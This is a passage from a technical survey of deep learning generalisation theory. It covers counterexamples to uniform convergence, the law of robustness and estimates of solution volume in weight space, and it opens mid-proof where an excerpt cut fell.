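2. Each of S and S′ is among the discarded datasets with probability at most δ. Both therefore remain with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half when δ ≤ 1/4.
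3. Almost every S produces a network that has a test error of at most some small ε and gets all of S′ wrong. So at least one such S remains together with its S′.
4. For this pair the gap is at least 1 − ε, and so is the bound.

We can't avoid this problem by discarding S′, because every network has its own bad dataset, and together these bad datasets make up nearly all possible datasets.

The network can be wrong on all of S′ and still have a small test error because of the geometry of high dimensions. Each point of S′ is 0.1 from a training point, whereas a new random point is typically about 1.3 from the nearest one, even with 65,536 training points. Even if the network were wrong everywhere on the other sphere within 60 degrees of any training point, these errors would cover less than 10^(−57) of that sphere, by Ball's bound on caps. In the paper's plots, the decision boundary bends around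 individual training points but mostly stays between the spheres in the regions between random test points.

### The same failure in a linear classifier

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved the failure for a linear classifier whose weights we can calculate exactly. Each input has a few informative coordinates, which equal 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. It also has n noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 32/n. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights on the informative coordinates are then 2Nu, and its weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training points' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

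An input's score times its label is positive if the classifier is right. The informative coordinates always contribute 4 to this value, and the noise contributes the inner product of the input's noise vector with the sum from training. For a new input, this inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(N/n), because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With n = 1000N the standard deviation is about 1, so the score times the label is 4 ± 1 for new inputs and the test error is about 0.004%.

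A training input's noise vector is part of the sum, so it adds its squared length, about 32, to that input's score, which comes to about 36. If we reverse the sign of the noise, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier misclassifies every training input. The reversed dataset is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the bound fails as it did on the spheres.

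Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, with a simple overall decision boundary and many tiny fluctuations that depend on the training set. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this limitation.

### Replies to the counterexamples

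The gap in these examples is harmless, since the network does worse on S′ than on new data. A useful guarantee only has to exclude a test error far above the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. They add that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided.

Counterexamples of this kind are impossible for one-sided bounds, because if every candidate has a test error of at most ε, no candidate's test error can exceed its error on any dataset by more than ε. But this argument assumes the low test error that a generalisation bound is supposed to prove.

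A more constructive reply is to require the bound to hold only for predictors with zero error on the dataset in question. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a linear regression problem in which ordinary uniform convergence provably fails, but this restricted bound succeeds for predictors with small weights. On the spheres, the restriction would exclude the damaging pair, the network trained on S and the dataset S′, because that network misclassifies every point in S′. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the approach to general linear regression with high-dimensional Gaussian data, where it explains benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well.

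*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replaces the learned classifier with a surrogate that behaves similarly on typical data but depends less on the training set. In the paper's example, inputs are strings of n random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half are ones. The learned classifier misclassifies only the strings formed by flipping every bit of a training string. With N training strings, its test error is at most N/2^n, but it gets every string in the flipped set wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

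The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string and replaces them with new random bits for each classification. Its errors no longer occur at fixed points, and its error on the opposites falls to about 2^(−k). Uniform convergence then gives a useful bound for the surrogate, which carries over to the original classifier. For n = 100 and N = 1000, discarding 20 bits of each string bounds the generalisation gap at 1.4%, and discarding 30 bounds it at about 0.001%.

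These replies show that uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation. But Negrea and colleagues knew exactly where their classifier's errors were, and the regression results cover linear models with Gaussian data. None of the three gives a tight bound for an ordinary deep network.

### The law of robustness

Counting candidates with a union bound also limits how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy labels. Smooth here means having a small Lipschitz constant L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on L for any family of functions with p parameters, under three assumptions:

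- The parameters are not astronomically large, and changing them slightly changes the function only slightly.
- Lipschitz functions of the inputs concentrate as they do on the sphere, or the inputs are a mixture of a few distributions with this property.
- The labels contain noise with variance σ², which no function of the input can predict.

With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is below σ² by at least ε has a Lipschitz constant of order at least

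(ε/σ) · √(Nn/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting N labels takes roughly N parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about Nn.

We use concentration of measure to calculate the chance that a fixed function f fits the data. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, the labels are random, half of them +1 and half −1, and f has Lipschitz constant L ≥ 2.

1. To fit the data, f must equal +1 on half the points and −1 on the other half. Let A and B be the sets where f takes these values. They are at least 2/L apart, because f can't change by 2 over a shorter distance.
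2. The midpoint argument for sets on the sphere gives μ(A) · μ(B) ≤ e^(−n/L²).
3. The chance that N/2 random points land in A and the other N/2 in B is therefore at most e^(−Nn/(2L²)).
4. For a family of M functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most M times this. It is tiny unless L is at least about √(Nn/(2 ln M)).

With p parameters of 32 bits each, ln M is about 22p, and L must be at least √(Nn/(44p)). For a million points in 1000 dimensions and a million parameters, this lower bound is 4.7. A much smoother function, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.6, also fits the data, because the closest pair among a million random points is about 1.25 apart. But a family with only a million parameters almost certainly doesn't contain such a function.

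To fit the data smoothly, Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at every training point, which takes N(n + 1) parameters, about a billion here. For models of intermediate size, they first project the data onto a random subspace of dimension p/N. This multiplies distances by about √(p/(Nn)), so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about √(Nn/p), which matches the lower bound.

Their full proof also covers functions that fit the labels only approximately. A function that beats the noise level must be correlated with the noise in the labels, which is unlikely for a nearly constant function. However, the constant is much worse. With the explicit constant in one of their theorems and ε = 0.5, the example above gives a lower bound of 0.03 instead of 4.7. Any function that takes both values ±1 on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the bound is vacuous. The law therefore describes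 how L scales but does not give usable numbers for a given network.

### Which dimension the law depends on

The dimension n appears in the law only because it sets how sharply Lipschitz functions concentrate. If the inputs lie on a 20-dimensional unit sphere inside the 1000-dimensional space, 20 replaces 1000 in the calculation, and the bound falls from 4.7 to 0.7, which is too weak to rule anything out. More generally, Bubeck and Sellke show that the law holds on a curved surface, with the surface's intrinsic dimension in place of n, if the surface satisfies a strong form of positive curvature.

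Unequal variance also weakens the law. For a Gaussian distribution rescaled to have typical length 1, n becomes the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. In the earlier example with one wide direction out of 1000, this ratio is only 11.

Separate clusters are less of a problem, because the argument applies within each cluster. But the theorem's constants are poor here too. With a million examples, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, its condition holds for at most three clusters.

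Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST by Madry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests between one and ten million parameters. Using all 784 pixel values as the dimension would give 47 million.

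For ImageNet, with 14 million images, they suggested that good robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and a billion. They called the comparison highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the choice of dimension. They cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would give only 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. The scale of the data also matters, because a k-dimensional sphere of radius r < 1 concentrates like a unit sphere of dimension k/r².

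Several later papers remove one assumption or another:

- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption of concentration. According to a summary in *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the resulting lower bounds for general bounded data is of order N^(1/n). For a million points this is 2.0 in 20 dimensions but 1.01 in 1000.
- *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (November 2026) covers inputs with exponential tails. For inputs known only to satisfy a Poincaré inequality, Bubeck and Sellke had already outlined a weaker law, L of order at least N√n/p, under which N√n parameters could be enough for a smooth fit.
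- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units, at the cost of one logarithmic factor. The limit matters for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.
- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers. It measures how confident the underlying scores are relative to their steepness, and again finds that a robust fit takes on the order of Nn parameters.

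The law gives a necessary condition, so a network with Nn parameters may still be far from smooth. It also relates smoothness to the error on the training set. Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection with robustness on new data as an open problem.

### Volume in weight space

The union bound counts every setting of the weights equally. But some functions occupy far more of weight space than others, and if training tends to find those functions, the number of settings is a misleading guide to generalisation. The volume a function occupies is hard to measure in high dimensions, for the same geometric reason that most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

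With p parameters, the volume of a region scales as its radius to the power p. For a million parameters, a 1% larger radius multiplies the volume by 1.01^1,000,000, or about e^9950. To measure the region around a trained network where its behaviour stays similar, we can start at the trained weights, move in a random direction u, and record the distance r(u) at which the behaviour changes too much. If the region contains the straight line from the trained weights to each of its points, its volume is the volume of the unit ball times the average of r(u)^p over all directions.

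Sampling random directions gives a useless estimate of the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance from the region's centre to its boundary and n is the dimension. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 10. The true average is 10^500,000, which is the ratio of the ellipsoid's volume to that of the unit ball. In a random direction, 1/r² is a weighted average of the inverse squares of the axis lengths. This average concentrates so sharply that r is about 1.41 in almost every direction, so the estimate is about 10^148,000. Nearly all the volume lies in directions that have about 99% of their squared length along the long axes. A random direction has 50%, give or take 0.07 percentage points, so no feasible sample would include one of these directions.

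Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, improved on this estimate. They defined the region by the network's behaviour, requiring its output probabilities to stay within an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the original. They replaced plain volume, which can be infinite when some weights have no effect, with probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network. They also stretched the random directions towards those in which the network is less sensitive, then corrected for the stretching. Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores the sensitivity information needed for this.

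Researchers can compare methods for estimating the volume of solutions without knowing its exact value. By Markov's inequality, an estimate is too high by a factor of 10^m or more with probability at most 10^(−m). Errors of thousands of orders of magnitude are therefore almost certainly underestimates, and the method with the highest estimate is the most accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. The true probability is therefore probably much higher, although any trained weights far out in the tails of the initial Gaussian would also lower the estimate. The estimate covers only the region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach. Reordering the units of a layer gives other regions with the same function, but for 1000 units this multiplies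 the probability by only about 10^2568, which is negligible here.

They also found that the estimated volume fell during training. To compare good and bad solutions, they trained two versions of a 3.4-million-parameter image network on CIFAR-10, one of which was "poisoned" by also rewarding errors on a set of held-out images. As they had predicted, the poisoned network had the smaller volume at the end of training, but it had the larger volume for much of training.

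### What the probability says about training

The chance of hitting the region around Pythia's weights by drawing weights at random is one in 10^360,000,000. Training instead follows the slope of the loss downhill, and a directed search can easily reach a set that random steps would practically never hit, as with caps on the sphere. The absolute probability is therefore a poor guide to how likely training was to produce this network or one like it.

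Let A and B be two regions of weight space where the network fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds that training ends in A rather than B into two factors. The first, which they call the volume ratio, is the ratio of the regions' probabilities under the initial distribution. The second measures how strongly training favours a typical point of A over a typical point of B. The volume hypothesis is that the volume ratio matters most, and that solutions that generalise well have much more volume than those that don't. Good generalisation would then come mainly from the network's architecture, and only secondarily from gradient descent.

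In the strongest form of the hypothesis, training samples exactly in proportion to volume and fit. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. For example, in a bowl-shaped valley, gradient descent narrows the spread of the weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, whereas exact sampling would leave a spread that matches the bowl's shape. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate valleys in proportion to volume and fit, but doesn't sample that way within each valley.

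Volume might favour good solutions because simple functions can be written in many ways. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. If a random guess hits the target function with probability q, guessing until something fits the data takes about 1/q tries. Learning then needs roughly as many examples as a uniform bound requires for 1/q candidates, regardless of the number of parameters. For Pythia's estimated q, such a bound would be vacuous with fewer than about 400 million independent examples.

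### Tests of the volume hypothesis

The direct test is Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data and then measures its test accuracy. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that it did about as well as gradient descent on small tasks. In 2024, Peleg and Hein attributed that result to the initialisation and the way the loss was normalised. In their experiments, gradient descent did better, and widening the network helped only gradient descent. But guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples, with two classes.

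*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples and ten classes with an algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm estimates how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy, without finding them by guessing. To make this feasible, the paper used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. For the smallest network, which has 75,958 weights, the table compares the typical test accuracy of all settings that fit the training data perfectly with that of gradient descent.

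| Training examples | MNIST, typical setting | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion MNIST, typical setting | Fashion MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow, which could explain why tests with few examples counted against the hypothesis and tests with many supported it. In the table, the advantage does shrink in percentage points. The ratio of errors, however, rose on MNIST, where the typical setting made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. They also found that with more training data, the test accuracies of the settings that fit perfectly concentrate more tightly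 around one value.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that whether Guess and Check generalises can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices must reproduce a simple matrix from a few measurements. For a broad class of activations, including linear ones, Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data. In a very wide linear product, the entries are nearly independent, so the measured ones give almost no information about the rest. With a linear activation and suitable normalisation, Guess and Check instead approaches perfect generalisation as more matrices are added to the product. Gradient descent generalised well in both cases.

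*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counting how often each labelling of a test set appeared. Scherlis and Belrose cite it as evidence that training approximately samples solutions in proportion to their volume. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used a small network that separates points on a spiral and found that the solutions with the largest volume had very high test accuracy.

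But a larger volume does not always mean better generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on a small dataset and on more data, then measured the volume around each solution using the loss on the small dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on more data were more accurate but occupied much less volume. Training on the small dataset almost never finds these solutions, which fits the idea that training favours larger volumes, but the larger regions it finds generalise worse. On a spiral dataset and on modular arithmetic, training sometimes found the smaller regions.

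These comparisons use 500 random directions per network and do not correct for sensitivity. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between networks are larger than the errors in the estimates. But the size of the underestimate depends on a region's shape, so two regions of equal volume can give very different estimates.

Networks sampled by volume can also do better than trained ones. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares the two on modular arithmetic, using the AdamW optimiser for training. After memorising new examples with noisy labels, the sampled networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%. Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent reached better solutions than the typical one, but here AdamW reached more fragile ones. In both cases, the volume of the solutions alone does not predict what training produces.
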